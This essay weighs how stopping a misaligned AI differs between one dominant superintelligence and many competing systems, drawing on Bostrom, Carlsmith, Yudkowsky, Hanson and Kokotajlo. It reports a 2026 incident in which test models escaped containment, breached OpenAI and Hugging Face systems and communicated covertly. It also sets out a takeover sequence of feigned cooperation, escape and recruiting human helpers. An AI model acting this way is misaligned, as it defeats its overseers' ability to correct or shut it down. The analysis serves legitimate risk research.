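# One Dominant Superintelligence or Many Competing AI Systems: What Each Means for Stopping Misaligned AI

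## What correcting a misaligned AI means

A central question in AI safety is whether people could stop a capable AI system once it had started to seek power its makers never meant it to have. The answer may depend on whether that system is far ahead of every other AI or one of many with similar abilities.

In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom describes one AI system pulling so far ahead that nobody can resist it. Later writers describe many AI systems of comparable ability that compete and cooperate with each other and with people, and argue that people could lose even if no single system won. The two dangers call for different precautions, because keeping any one system from getting too far ahead would address the first but might do little about the second, where power is already spread out.

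Much of the vocabulary for comparing them comes from the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021).

### Misaligned power-seeking

Misaligned behaviour is unintended behaviour that comes from a problem with an AI system's objectives, and it can be highly competent. Carlsmith compares it to an employee stealing from the company rather than giving a bad presentation. A trading system that loses money because it misjudged a share price also acts against its designers' wishes, but it isn't misaligned, because it had the right objective and pursued it badly.

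Misaligned behaviour does not always involve seeking power. Suppose the developers of an AI system that runs an electrical grid want it to supply towns A and B, but a flaw in its objectives leads it to supply only town A during certain storms. People in town B may suffer badly, but the harm does not spread. If the system instead hacks into extra computers to plan its deliveries better, or resists the engineers who try to take it off the grid, it is engaging in misaligned power-seeking, which means gaining or keeping power in ways its developers did not intend.

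The usual reason to expect such behaviour is that power helps with almost any goal, an idea known as instrumental convergence. In a 2025 essay, Carlsmith conceded that he had earlier left this idea too vague. Power may be useful to a system without grabbing it being the best option. The attempt might fail, failure might leave the system much worse off, and it might do well enough by continuing its work. So the prospect of correction matters before anything has gone wrong, because a system that is likely to fail has less reason to try. It also has more reason to wait or to hide what it is doing, and a more capable system can better judge which attempts people would catch.

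### Correction, shutdown and containment

Correction means that people notice an AI system's misaligned power-seeking and prevent the system from gaining or keeping the power it seeks. In Carlsmith's easy case, a laboratory notices an AI system trying to open a Bitcoin wallet and shuts it down. In his hard case, the system has already hacked into other computers and copied itself onto an unknown number of them around the world. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) similarly says that stopping an AI system is fairly straightforward if it runs in a few data centres that people can find, and far harder if copies have spread to personal computers.

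Shutdown is the most direct form of correction. It means stopping an AI system on every machine where it runs, so it is incomplete if even one copy is overlooked. Containment only limits what a running system can reach or affect. A developer can contain a model in advance, for example by testing it on machines with no internet connection. Governments and companies might also have to contain a model after it escapes, by cutting off the computers, networks or electricity it depends on. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) focuses on containment after an escape, and treats a system as contained even if it survives, as long as it cannot operate freely. If responders lift the restrictions before they have dealt with the system itself, it could operate freely again.

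People can often stop a misaligned AI by switching off the computers it runs on. According to *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), though, this depends on people being able to identify the dangerous activity in time, trace it to components they can reach, and interrupt it without creating a worse hazard. The AI's effects may also continue after it is switched off if other people or systems have already acted on its output.

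An incident in July 2026 met only some of these conditions. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how models being tested on their hacking skills got around the controls that isolated them from the internet. They broke into parts of OpenAI's own research infrastructure and into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* dates the Hugging Face compromise to 11–13 July. OpenAI detected suspicious internal activity only on 19 July, about a week later, and took its first containment measures the next day. Finding the agents was a smaller problem, since none of them left OpenAI's network, according to the OECD's news summary, *OpenAI Investigates AI Agents Escaping Containment and Causing Security Breaches* (2026). In that respect, the incident was more like the Bitcoin wallet than like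 copies scattered around the world.

Whether the incident was misaligned power-seeking is debatable. Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity specialist at the University of Surrey, told Scientific American that the agent had not "gone rogue" but had cheated to complete its task. OpenAI nevertheless calls the models' actions misaligned with the goals of their tasks. Carlsmith's definition does not require a system to want power for its own sake, and his examples include hacking and breaking out of a contained environment, so this sort of cheating can qualify. Woodward's point matters more for how hard correction would be. An agent that takes access to pass a test has little use for it afterward, whereas an agent with plans that extend years ahead would have reason to keep it.

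Official documents more often use the term "loss of control". The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, quoted in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025), uses it for people losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. The 2026 International AI Safety Report, as quoted by Gruetzemacher, has a stricter definition, under which nobody controls the system or systems any longer and regaining control would be extremely costly or impossible. The costly cases matter because people may be able to stop a system but be unwilling to accept the consequences. At the severe end of Gruetzemacher's scale, responders would shut down power supplies and factories and accept catastrophic damage from doing so. Delay makes cases more severe. RAND's *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*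 warns that containment may not work if AI systems gain control over significant resources before anyone detects the risk.

Correction has a definite place in Carlsmith's larger argument, which has six steps and runs to the year 2070:

1. It becomes possible and affordable to build AI systems that are highly capable, make plans, and model accurately what power would do for them.
2. People have strong incentives to build them.
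3. Building systems that would not seek unintended power is much harder than building ones that would, but that still look attractive to deploy.
4. Some deployed systems do seek power in unintended ways, with damage on the order of a trillion dollars or more.
5. This power-seeking grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power.
6. That loss is an existential catastrophe, meaning that it drastically reduces what human civilisation could become.

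Correction could prevent the fourth step from leading to the fifth. In 2021 he gave the fifth step a 40 percent chance if the first four came true, so even after a trillion dollars of damage he thought it somewhat more likely than not that humanity would avoid the worst. His estimate for the whole chain was about 5 percent, which he raised to more than 10 percent in 2022. The fifth step concerns misaligned power-seeking "in aggregate", meaning the total power taken by all the systems, so it could happen without any one of them becoming dominant.

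### Five ideas of takeoff

The time available for correction depends partly on takeoff, the passage from a lower level of frontier AI capability to a much higher and riskier one. People tend to imagine takeoff as one dramatic event. Carlsmith finds five separate ideas in it:

- Fast takeoff: the passage takes very little time.
- Discontinuous takeoff: it goes much faster than an extrapolation from past progress would have predicted.
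- Concentrated takeoff: it leaves one actor or group, which could be a misaligned AI system, with much more powerful AI than anyone else has.
- Intelligence explosion: AI speeds up the development of AI, and for some period this feedback makes capabilities grow explosively.
- Recursive self-improvement: a particular AI system improves itself, then uses its improved abilities to do so again.

Only concentrated takeoff is about who ends up with the power. The others are easy to confuse, but one can happen without another. Progress can be fast without being discontinuous if it has been steep for years. An intelligence explosion could come from thousands of AI systems doing research for many laboratories, with no system working on itself. A system could also improve itself without causing an intelligence explosion, if each round of improvement is harder than the last and the process gradually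 stops.

Suppose five developers own large stocks of chips, and one of them publishes a training method that gets far more out of the same hardware. The other four adopt it within weeks, and three months later all five have passed from the lower level of capability to the higher one. This takeoff is fast and very likely discontinuous, but none of the five has gained much on the others. It also doesn't require AI to speed up AI research. Bostrom calls the starting condition a hardware overhang, meaning that the computing power is already available when software able to exploit it arrives.

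Speed would still make correction harder in this example. An early, survivable case of misaligned power-seeking (a warning shot) helps only if developers have time to learn from it, and three months is not long. Speed also tends to increase concentration, but doesn't guarantee it, because a lead of a few weeks is worth more when capabilities change a lot in that time. Carlsmith argues that the risk is serious without assuming any of the five ideas.

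### One dominant agent or several

A world is unipolar if one agent dominates it and multipolar if several agents have comparable power. In the older, unipolar picture of catastrophe, one AI system gains a decisive strategic advantage (DSA), which is a lead in technology and other resources large enough to let it dominate the world completely.

Whether the world is unipolar or multipolar does not determine how people fare. If a government dominated the world with the help of obedient AI systems, the world would be unipolar and people would have plenty to fear from that government, but the problem would not be misaligned AI. Carlsmith uses chimpanzees to illustrate the multipolar case. They are disempowered even though no single human or human institution rules the world.

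Polarity does affect the opposition a misaligned system meets. Whether its attempt to gain power succeeds depends on its own abilities and on the strength of its opponents, which may include other AI systems, some of them helping people detect and block misbehaviour. In a multipolar world, a misaligned system faces rivals with abilities close to its own, which may oppose it or may be misaligned themselves and join its attempt.

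### How to count AI systems

All of this assumes a clear distinction between one AI system and several. But a developer can load the same weights, the numbers a model acquires in training, onto a thousand machines and give each copy a different task. It isn't obvious whether the result is one AI system or a thousand.

Carlsmith has given two answers to the question of when several running AIs count as a single agent. A footnote to his 2025 essay describes the rule he used to follow, which requires that the AIs work towards the same outcomes in the world, described without reference to any particular copy, and that they share a lineage, as copies or updates of one model do. He illustrates the rule with human clones. If you are selfish, your clones are separate people whose interests compete with yours, but if you are altruistic, they are in effect more of you. A friend who shares your altruism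 is still someone else, because you have no common origin.

The essay itself puts forward a simpler rule, on which one copy of the weights is one AI and every other copy is a different one. The two rules give quite different totals:

| Case | Earlier rule | 2025 rule |
|---|---|---|
| A thousand copies of one model, all working towards the same outcome | One agent | A thousand |
| A thousand copies of one model, each seeking power for itself | A thousand | A thousand |
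| A model and a successor that it trained to share its goals | One agent | Two |
| Models from two developers that happen to have similar goals | Two | Two |

Carlsmith admits that the simpler rule has odd results too. One conversation with a chatbot may draw on several copies of the weights, and it would be strange to tell the user she had spoken to several AIs. He also considers a single copy that escapes, multiplies, and takes over with the help of its duplicates. He is inclined to call that a takeover by one AI, because the loss of control began with one, even though under his rule there would be many. Weights may also be the wrong unit. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) counts certain kinds of prompts, and the databases a system retrieves information from, as part of the AI system, so two copies with identical weights could belong to different systems.

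Much of the argument depends on whether copies of a model count as one agent or many. If a thousand cooperating copies are one agent, their takeover fits the older picture of a single AI taking control, and a world in which one model does most of the work may be close to unipolar. If they are a thousand agents, the same takeover is a conspiracy among many, though the danger hasn't changed.

Carlsmith therefore recommends keeping track of the three considerations that the label stands for. The first is how easily the AIs could coordinate. Two copies need some way to communicate, which a developer can monitor or block, whereas a single copy needs none. The second is whether they would have a motive to coordinate, either because they share long-term goals or because each expects to gain from a deal. The third is how correlated their faults are. If one copy is misaligned, its duplicates very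 probably are too. A model that another company trained by different methods is less likely to share the fault, though similar methods can produce similar faults.

Suppose a developer has 900 copies of a model writing software and 100 more checking the work. By the 2025 rule, it has 100 inspectors. But if the flaw is in the weights, every inspector shares it, and 100 checks may be little better than one. Keeping the writers and inspectors from exchanging messages could still help, although the models in the July incident found unauthorised ways to communicate. Shutting the model down requires stopping every running copy, whether or not each would be considered a separate agent.

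At the end of 2026, the world looks multipolar if one counts developers, since several have frontier models of broadly similar ability. The picture is less clear if one counts agents, because companies now deploy them in large teams, and many members of a team may be copies of the same model. Leading developers also have stronger models than the ones they have released. According to OpenAI, the main driver of the July incident was a highly capable research model that the company used only internally.

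## The argument that one AI system could gain a decisive strategic advantage

In chapter 5 of *Superintelligence*, Bostrom defines a decisive strategic advantage (DSA) as the ability to dominate the world completely, so an agent could have one and never use it. Having a stronger model than anyone else doesn't by itself give a developer, or the model, a DSA, and Bostrom considers what would.

If the agent used its strategic advantage, it could create a singleton. Bostrom (2005), in *What is a Singleton?*, defines this as a world order with "a single decision-making agency at the highest level". The agency can prevent any threat to its own supremacy, from inside or outside, and it controls major features of its domain, such as taxation and territory. A singleton could be a world dictatorship, a democratic world republic, or even a moral code that spread everywhere because its followers enforced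 it. The people living under it could still pursue their own goals, as citizens of a liberal state do. Bostrom thought it more likely than not that life from Earth would eventually form a singleton. He argued that a singleton could end arms races, but warned that "if a singleton goes bad, a whole civilization goes bad".

### Superintelligence, leads and lesser advantages

A superintelligence, an intellect that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually every domain, might still lack a decisive strategic advantage. If five superintelligences had equal abilities, perhaps none could dominate the others. Katja Grace (2014), in *Superintelligence 7*, adds that copies of one enormously capable AI might work for different owners all over society. Together the copies could outperform the rest of humanity without giving anyone a strategic advantage, and she notes that new technologies usually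 spread this way.

A DSA also doesn't strictly require superintelligence. Kaj Sotala (2018), in *Some conceptual highlights from "Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk"*, points out that an AI could have just the abilities needed for a takeover and be mediocre at everything else. The abilities he suggests are biological warfare, cyberwarfare and social manipulation. How good the AI would have to be at any of these depends on the world's defences against it.

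A lead is a length of time, whereas a DSA depends on what the opponents can do. The EA Forum's *Decisive strategic advantage* observes that a technology sufficient to dominate the world in the year 1000 might not be enough today. Koichi Takahashi (2018), in *Scenarios and branch points to future machine intelligence*, sets a stricter standard, requiring an effective countermeasure to every move the opponents could make. Being slightly cleverer than the opponents would not meet it. Predicting their moves gets harder so quickly as the situation grows more complex that a large increase in computing power may add only a little foresight.

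Sotala also proposes a lower threshold, a "major strategic advantage", which is enough to pose a catastrophic risk to human society. He defines a catastrophe as something that does serious damage worldwide and kills at least ten million people. An AI that wrecked civilisation and destroyed itself in the process would have had a major strategic advantage, even if it could never have achieved dominance.

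The lower threshold matters because an AI might act before it could win outright. Suppose two AI systems could each gain a decisive strategic advantage if they prepared for long enough. The longer one waits, the more likely the other is to move first, so each has reason to act when its own chances are highest, even if they are slim. In one of Sotala's scenarios, several escaped AIs reason this way and do catastrophic damage before people contain them.

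### The steps of the argument

Bostrom's case that one AI could come to dominate the world has four premises:

1. One project is ahead of the others.
2. Takeoff is short compared with its lead, so the project comes out of takeoff far more capable than any rival.
3. That gain in capability converts into control.
4. Whoever has the advantage uses it.

For a misaligned AI to win, the system itself must also hold the advantage, not just the people who built it. Bostrom thinks a project that controlled the first superintelligence would probably have a decisive strategic advantage, but that the system itself would hold that power more directly and might prevail against its makers as well as everyone else.

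### How a lead compares with takeoff

Some project is always ahead, so the size of the gap is what counts. Bostrom gives rough gaps between the first and second superpower to acquire each of six technologies during the Cold War:

| Technology | Gap in months |
|---|---|
| Fission bomb | 49 |
| Fusion bomb | 36 |
| Satellite launch | 4 |
| Human spaceflight | 1 |
| Intercontinental ballistic missile | 4 |
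| Missile with several independently aimed warheads | 60 |

Bostrom compares these gaps with three classes of takeoff, which *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) summarises as fast (minutes to days), moderate (months to years) and slow (decades to centuries). All six gaps are longer than a fast takeoff and shorter than a slow one. Six cases from one rivalry are weak evidence about AI, and all involved building large machines. He suggests that mathematical inventions may be a closer comparison. British government cryptographers knew two of the main ideas behind public-key encryption in the early 1970s, several years before academics found them independently.

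Imitation tends to shrink a lead, though perhaps not when the lead is very large. Bostrom compares the followers to racing cyclists, who get shelter from the riders in front unless they fall too far behind. A project far behind the leader may be unable to use the leader's discoveries because they depend on tools it doesn't have. An AI system might also leak less information than a company, since it has no disgruntled employees for a rival to bribe or hire.

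Suppose one project is four months ahead of the next, and takeoff multiplies an AI's capability a thousandfold. If takeoff lasts two weeks, the leader finishes three and a half months before its rival begins. During that time it is about a thousand times as capable as the rival. If takeoff lasts three years, the rival is 32 months into its own takeoff when the leader finishes. If capability grows at a constant percentage rate, the rival's capability has grown 464-fold by then, so the leader is only about twice as capable.

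But growth may speed up during the takeoff. In Bostrom's example, takeoff lasts a year and the leader is six months ahead. The AI takes nine months to reach the crossover, the point at which it contributes more to its own improvement than everyone else does, and three more to reach strong superintelligence. The leader therefore reaches strong superintelligence three months before its rival reaches the crossover. Bostrom thinks this would give the leader a DSA.

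The same could happen in the three-year case. If the stretch after the crossover took nine months, the rival, four months behind, would be five months into it when the leader finished, and might still be able to resist. If it took three months, the rival would not yet have reached the crossover. A four-month lead could therefore be decisive even in a long takeoff, if most of the gain came in a short burst at the end.

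Bostrom's reason for expecting a burst is that an AI's intelligence grows at a rate equal to the effort going into improving it, divided by the difficulty of improving it:

dI/dt = O / R

Here I is intelligence, O is the effort (his "optimization power") and R is the difficulty (his "recalcitrance"). The effort comes mainly from people before the crossover and mainly from the AI afterwards, so each improvement then increases the effort available for the next. If R stays constant and O equals I, intelligence grows exponentially.

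Growth is faster still if improvement also gets easier as capability rises. Bostrom considers a system whose capability, I, doubles every 18 months while people supply a constant effort, c, and the difficulty of improving it is proportional to 1/I. Once the system adds its own effort, its growth rate is dI/dt = (c + I) × I. From the point where its effort matches people's, capability doubles in 7.5 months and grows a thousandfold within 17.9 months. He offers this only as an illustration and says nobody has a good picture of how the difficulty would change around human level.

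That admission leaves a large gap in the argument. *Superintelligence 6* objects that effort on all kinds of projects keeps rising without any of them taking over the world, and that Bostrom gives no numbers that would distinguish AI from these projects. *Critique of Superintelligence Part 2* argues that his arguments for a fast takeoff are circular because each is plausible only if some key part of the takeoff is already fast. The equation isn't circular, but it doesn't give the value of R.

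According to Pimpale's *Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage*, many early writers imagined AI programs closer to old chess engines, which could have rewritten themselves without lengthy training. Companies instead built large language models, which do need that training, so Pimpale expects them to take months to years to become strongly superintelligent, long enough for several projects to take off at once.

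### From capability to control

Bostrom lists six abilities that could turn intelligence into power: improving AI, planning, persuasion, hacking, inventing technology and earning money. An AI that was good enough at improving AI could use that ability to acquire the others. In his example of a takeover, the AI improves itself, then pretends to be cooperative while it escapes, earns money, and recruits human helpers or hijacks automated laboratories. It acts openly only once it is strong enough not to need secrecy.

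People would have many ways to resist without matching the AI's intelligence. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) raises the possibility that military strength depends mainly on having many important weapons, such as drones. On this view, a DSA might require a lead big enough to undermine other countries' nuclear deterrents, for example through new kinds of weapons.

Inventing such weapons would probably take experiments, and an experiment can take just as long however clever the experimenter is. *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence* (2026) develops this argument using simulated research problems. When the remaining steps were easy, even an agent acting at random soon found useful ones, and intelligence made the work only 1.8 times as fast. Intelligence helped much more when there were many misleading possibilities, but those problems also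 take the most testing. An AI could avoid much of this difficulty if it relied on persuasion or existing weapons rather than new physical technology.

### Why an AI might use its advantage

A human group with a decisive strategic advantage might well not use it. Bostrom gives several reasons for this and argues that they need not apply to an AI.

People usually value additional resources less as they acquire more. Few would stake everything they own on a fifty-fifty chance of doubling it, and a state won't normally risk all its territory for a one-in-ten chance of a tenfold expansion. An AI that valued each additional resource as much as the last might take such gambles. People also refuse to do some things whatever the benefit, and they hesitate to take irreversible steps because revolutions often turn out badly. A superintelligence might not have these scruples, and it might be better at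 predicting the results of its actions.

Conspirators also have reason to distrust one another. If sixty people out of a hundred seize power together, thirty-five of them could then turn on the other twenty-five, and twenty of those thirty-five on the remaining fifteen. Anyone who foresees this has a reason to leave the existing rules alone. A single unified agent has no partners who could betray it, and neither would a thousand copies of one model if they all shared a goal. Bostrom's point is weaker if each copy wants power for itself.

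These arguments explain why an AI might lack human reasons for restraint, but not why it would want to take over. Wu (2022) objects in *Possibilities and Implications of the Multi-AI Competition* that ruling the world might not be the best way for an AI with several objectives to satisfy them all. Bostrom also claims only that an AI *need not* share human caution, so developers might still succeed in training some of it in.

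People who control an obedient AI might also be tempted to use a decisive strategic advantage. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) describes how the first country or company to build superintelligence could use this advantage to forcibly stop all other AI programmes. That would create a singleton under human control. This possibility gives rivals a reason to fear losing the race even if they don't fear misalignment.

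### The American nuclear monopoly

The United States built nuclear weapons in 1945, and no other country had them until 1949. Leopold Aschenbrenner uses this period as the precedent for superintelligence in *The Free World Must Prevail*, part of his essay series *Situational Awareness* (2024). He expects superintelligence to give its owners "complete dominance" over everyone else. Bostrom writes more cautiously that the United States may have had a decisive military advantage then, or been in a position to achieve one.

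He describes two ways the United States might have created a singleton. It could have built bombs as fast as possible and threatened to destroy the industry behind any rival nuclear programme, carrying out the threat if necessary. The philosopher Bertrand Russell and the mathematician John von Neumann both advocated launching or threatening a first strike. Or it could have traded its nuclear monopoly for a strong international government. It tried a version of this in 1946 with the Baruch Plan, which would have put uranium mining and nuclear technology under a United Nations agency and removed the great powers' vetoes on nuclear matters. Stalin refused because he saw that other countries could easily outvote the Soviet Union.

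Readers of Grace's summary disagreed about whether force would have worked. One thought that the United States could have attacked Soviet cities with the few bombs it had, then built more before the Soviet Union could recover. Another replied that the Soviet Union had already recovered from losing much of its territory and army, and most of its factories, in the German invasion of 1941–42. This reader added that it also had good air defences and might have responded by overrunning the rest of Europe.

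I think the reply is stronger than the argument it answers only if we distinguish domination from destruction, as the EA Forum entry recommends.

The United States could have done terrible damage, but it could not have governed what was left. It also fails Takahashi's stricter test, because it had no sure way to stop a Soviet army marching west. Wu likewise concludes that the gap between the two countries was too small for dominance.

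Pimpale reaches a similar conclusion for a different reason. He counts an advantage as a DSA only if its owner might plausibly be willing to use it, and he quotes President Eisenhower's objection to a nuclear war: "There just aren't enough bulldozers to scrape the bodies off the streets." Eisenhower took office in 1953, after the monopoly had ended, but Pimpale notes that only the United States then had a practical means of delivering the bombs. Bostrom treats ability and willingness separately, which is more useful for thinking about misaligned AI, since such a system might not care how many people it killed. Pimpale accepts that the same weapon could be a DSA for one actor and not for another.

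The US nuclear monopoly is therefore best seen as a long lead that might have become a DSA, rather than a DSA that went unused. Four years as the only country with atomic bombs did not make domination easy, because the United States would still have had to make bombs in quantity, deliver them and control the territory afterwards. An AI's lead would be worth more if takeoff also gave it an easy way to do those things. Bostrom imagines a country so advanced that it could disarm all the others at the press of a button, without hurting anyone, and thinks a first strike would then be far more tempting.

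### Yudkowsky and Hanson on the lone project

The idea that one project could get far ahead of the rest of the world is older than Bostrom's book. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson debated it on a blog in late 2008, and *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013) collects their posts. "Foom" is their word for an AI improving its own abilities very quickly. Yudkowsky expects this to happen within a single AI that gets ahead of everything else.

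To gain a decisive advantage, one project would have to out-innovate billions of people. Yudkowsky's *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013) argues that this may be possible because humanity applies very little of its brainpower to any particular problem. Most people aren't scientists, and most scientists work on something else. Scientists also need sleep and years of schooling, and they can share ideas only through slow channels such as speech, while an AI could copy what one part of it had learned straight to another. Given these inefficiencies, Yudkowsky suspects that a moderately well-funded project could buy enough computing power to match the brainpower that civilisation effectively applies to improving AI.

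Yudkowsky's most vivid evidence is a 1999 chess game in which Garry Kasparov played a team of more than fifty thousand people over the internet. About five thousand voted on a typical move. The team played far better than its best members could have alone, but Kasparov won after 62 moves. Yudkowsky takes this to show how bad people are at combining their thinking. He later learned that Kasparov had been reading the team's online discussions, and conceded that this substantially weakened the evidence.

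Hanson replies with an imaginary company, UberTool, which plans to improve a set of tools, use them to make better tools, and keep everything secret until it can take over most industries. Investors would want to know why this should work for UberTool when it has worked for nobody else. The closest real example he knows is Douglas Engelbart, who saw in 1962 that computers could help people build better computer tools. By 1968 his team was demonstrating the mouse, video conferencing and hypertext. If a few brilliant insights were enough, Engelbart should have raced ahead, but he lost most of his funding in the early 1970s and the team broke up. Hanson argues that useful tools also need "thousands of small insights", which usually accumulate across a large community of builders and users.

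Hanson and Yudkowsky agree on much of what would put a winner far ahead of its competitors. Hanson's list includes early wins that make later ones easier, and designs whose quality depends on a few crucial choices. Leaked information, shared standards and dependence on other firms all narrow the lead. Yudkowsky accepts the list and adds the speed at which a competitor's output feeds back into its own improvement. He argues that this feedback explains why human brains took over the world and Engelbart didn't. Hanson doesn't see why AIs should gain more from early wins than human teams with good tools do.

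The development of large language models has not clearly proved either Yudkowsky or Hanson right. Developers got broad abilities by scaling up general training methods, which fits poorly with Hanson's picture of thousands of separately built components. But several companies did this, and Yudkowsky has acknowledged that capabilities grew a great deal without the self-improvement he had thought would be necessary. He now finds it more plausible that AI could spend some time above human ability before any foom begins.

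### Which claims still need a single system

*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, illustrates the danger with a story about one AI, called Sable, that takes over. But the conclusion in the title depends on AI becoming far more capable than people while having goals people did not intend, and both could be true of several AIs as well as one.

The same is true of *The Problem* (2024), a statement by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where both men work. It argues that AI progress won't stop at human level, and that AI which can redesign itself may improve faster and faster. Its evidence is that Go programs went from never winning a match against the weakest human professionals to never losing one against the strongest within a year. This is evidence of how quickly AI can pass people, but not of how far ahead one AI would be of another.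 MIRI also writes of the danger of building "ASIs" (artificial superintelligences), in the plural.

A single system is necessary for the narrower claim that no other AI would be strong enough to resist the winner or demand a share of the power. Hanson disputes this claim. He argues that if innovations are numerous, small and widely shared, many projects should advance together. Daniel Kokotajlo (2019) reports hearing this expectation often, and Paul Christiano has developed it into a case for gradual takeoff. Even if Hanson is right, people could fall behind all of the AI systems at once, and Yudkowsky expects superintelligences to be able to cooperate with one another at humanity's expense.

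## Whether a lead in time becomes power over everyone else

Bostrom's argument requires that a lead in time become power over everyone else, which takes two steps. The leader's AI must become far more capable than any rival's, and that capability must be enough to overcome everyone else, including states with armies and nuclear weapons. Either step could fail even if the other succeeded. A company might build a system far better than its competitors' and still be unable to defeat an army. Or it might learn how to defeat any army only a few weeks before its competitors did.

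### Christiano's case for gradual takeoff

The AI researcher Paul Christiano argued against a sudden leap in AI capability in his 2018 essay *Takeoff speeds*. He expected somebody to build a slightly worse system before anyone built an incredibly powerful one. That system would be easier to build and nearly as useful, so it would already have changed the economy and the military balance. The first superintelligence would then face opponents with AI almost as good.

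Christiano made this testable by predicting that world output would double over a complete four-year period before it first doubled within a single year. Output that grows 3 percent a year doubles in about 23 years, while doubling in four years requires growth of about 19 percent a year. Even his "slow" takeoff would therefore be extremely fast by historical standards, and he thought people could easily mishandle it.

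Christiano considered the difference between humans and chimpanzees the best argument against his view. A chimpanzee's brain is about a third the size of a human's, but chimpanzees have almost no technology, which suggests that a modest improvement in a brain can bring an enormous jump in power. He replied that evolution was not selecting chimpanzees for their ability to invent things. AI developers try to make every version useful, so he expected usefulness to rise more smoothly.

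In a passage-by-passage response to the essay in 2021, Yudkowsky objects that a precursor with 95 percent of a technology may have much less than 10 percent of its effect. An hour before the first nuclear reactor sustained a chain reaction, it was almost the same machine, but it did nothing remarkable. He also expects regulation to keep weaker AI from changing the economy much. An AI that designs a vaccine in an hour saves little time if people can already design one in a day and then have to wait for approval.

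In another of his examples, an AI that could hide 95 percent of what it was doing would have good reason to behave well, because its operators might still catch it, while an AI that could hide everything would have much less reason. The second AI might be only slightly more capable but behave completely differently, so a gradual takeoff doesn't guarantee a warning shot.

### Kokotajlo's argument and the mistake he found in it

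The AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo argued in 2019 that one project could gain a DSA even in a gradual takeoff. He started from Christiano's expectation that the arrival of advanced AI would resemble the Industrial Revolution, only 10 to 100 times faster, and reasoned as follows:

1. Since the Industrial Revolution, a 30-year technological lead over everyone else would have been enough to take over the world.
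2. If progress is 10 to 100 times faster, a lead of between 0.3 and 3 years is worth as much.
3. Technology projects often have leads of that length.
4. A leading AI project could keep its lead for a few years by hoarding its discoveries.

Kokotajlo concluded that even a gradual takeoff had at least a 30 percent chance of giving one project or AI the ability to take over. To illustrate the first step, he imagined the Germany of 1939 arriving in the world of 1910. A reader objected that its tanks would have run out of fuel because the economy of 1910 couldn't supply them. Kokotajlo answered that Germany could have reorganised its economy in a year or two and then conquered the world.

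Kokotajlo also had to explain why no country had done this during the Industrial Revolution. Britain tried to keep its new machines at home, but spies and entrepreneurs smuggled out the designs. He thought that a company would leak less than a whole economy and would need to keep its secrets for only a few years.

Kokotajlo withdrew the argument in early 2021. His *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* explains that he had confused a lead measured in ideas with a lead measured in time. Suppose every project gains ten ideas a month and the leader has 30 that nobody else has, which puts it three months ahead. If every project speeds up to 100 ideas a month, the others can make up those 30 ideas in about nine days. The leader would need 300 private ideas to stay three months ahead.

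Kokotajlo compares the projects to two identical cars that accelerate onto a motorway three seconds apart. If each project relies only on its own discoveries, the distance between the cars grows, but the second car stays three seconds behind. If 90 percent of the leader's new ideas come from public research, it is as though a strong wind were pushing both cars. The distance still grows slightly, but the gap in time becomes much shorter.

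The correction undermines the claim that a leader could easily keep its lead, but not the claim that such a lead would be decisive. Kokotajlo still thought that a company would probably gain a decisive strategic advantage if it did about 30 percent of the strategically relevant research at the start of a takeoff lasting several years. Christiano accepted that a major country could pull ahead and win a war easily, but doubted that a company could.

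### What a three-month lead is worth

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, measures their capability by time horizon. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person would need to do the tasks that the model completes 50% of the time. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026), METR reported that time horizons on its tasks, which mostly involve software, were doubling about every 3.6 months.

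If the leader is L months ahead and capability doubles every D months, the leader is ahead by a factor of 2^(L/D). A three-month lead at the current pace gives

2^(3/3.6) ≈ 1.8

If progress runs ten times faster, capability doubles every 0.36 months, and the same lead gives

2^(3/0.36) ≈ 320

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) describe a population of AI systems doing AI research without people. They treat a tenfold speed-up, which would fit a decade of AI development into a year, as a modest result.

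METR estimates that the best public models can do up to 27 hours of work on its newer, harder tasks. If a rival's model could do 27 hours, a model 1.8 times ahead could do about 48, and one 320 times ahead could do about 8,700, or more than four years of full-time work.

But the second calculation assumes that the leader is still three months ahead after progress speeds up, an assumption Kokotajlo had to give up. If the speed-up comes from research everyone can use, the lead may shrink to nine days, and the factor is 1.8 again. The factor approaches 320 only if the leader's own discoveries drive its progress and stay private.

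A time horizon also doesn't measure power. A model that can do tasks twice as long doesn't have twice the money, computing power or influence, and it may not be twice as good at persuasion or at running a factory. A 50% success rate may be enough in software, where a model can often run a test and try again, but a model that fails at a coup may not get a second attempt. The same model also has much better prospects in charge of a company's servers than on a sealed test machine.

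### How far apart the developers are

AI risk researcher Ajeya Cotra writes in her newsletter, Planned Obsolescence, that the leading companies, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, have been within a few months of each other on the relevant trends for the last couple of years. The best open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are Chinese and some months behind the best closed ones. At METR's doubling rate, a six-month gap would be a factor of about 3.2.

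These comparisons involve publicly available models, so a developer that releases its models quickly may look ahead of one that tests them for longer. If a company kept a breakthrough to itself, release dates wouldn't reveal it until later, and the unreleased models are the ones the company would use for its own research.

Cotra expects these gaps to matter more once AI can do AI research as well as people can. A lead of a few months might then be enough for the leader to develop AI vastly more powerful than its competitors', though she says this depends heavily on the speed of takeoff.

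### What widens or narrows a lead

A developer can protect its lead by keeping its best model internal, so that outsiders learn less from it while its own researchers benefit from it every day. A leader may also find it easier to attract investment and talented staff. Kokotajlo adds that large companies sometimes lobby for regulations that slow their competitors.

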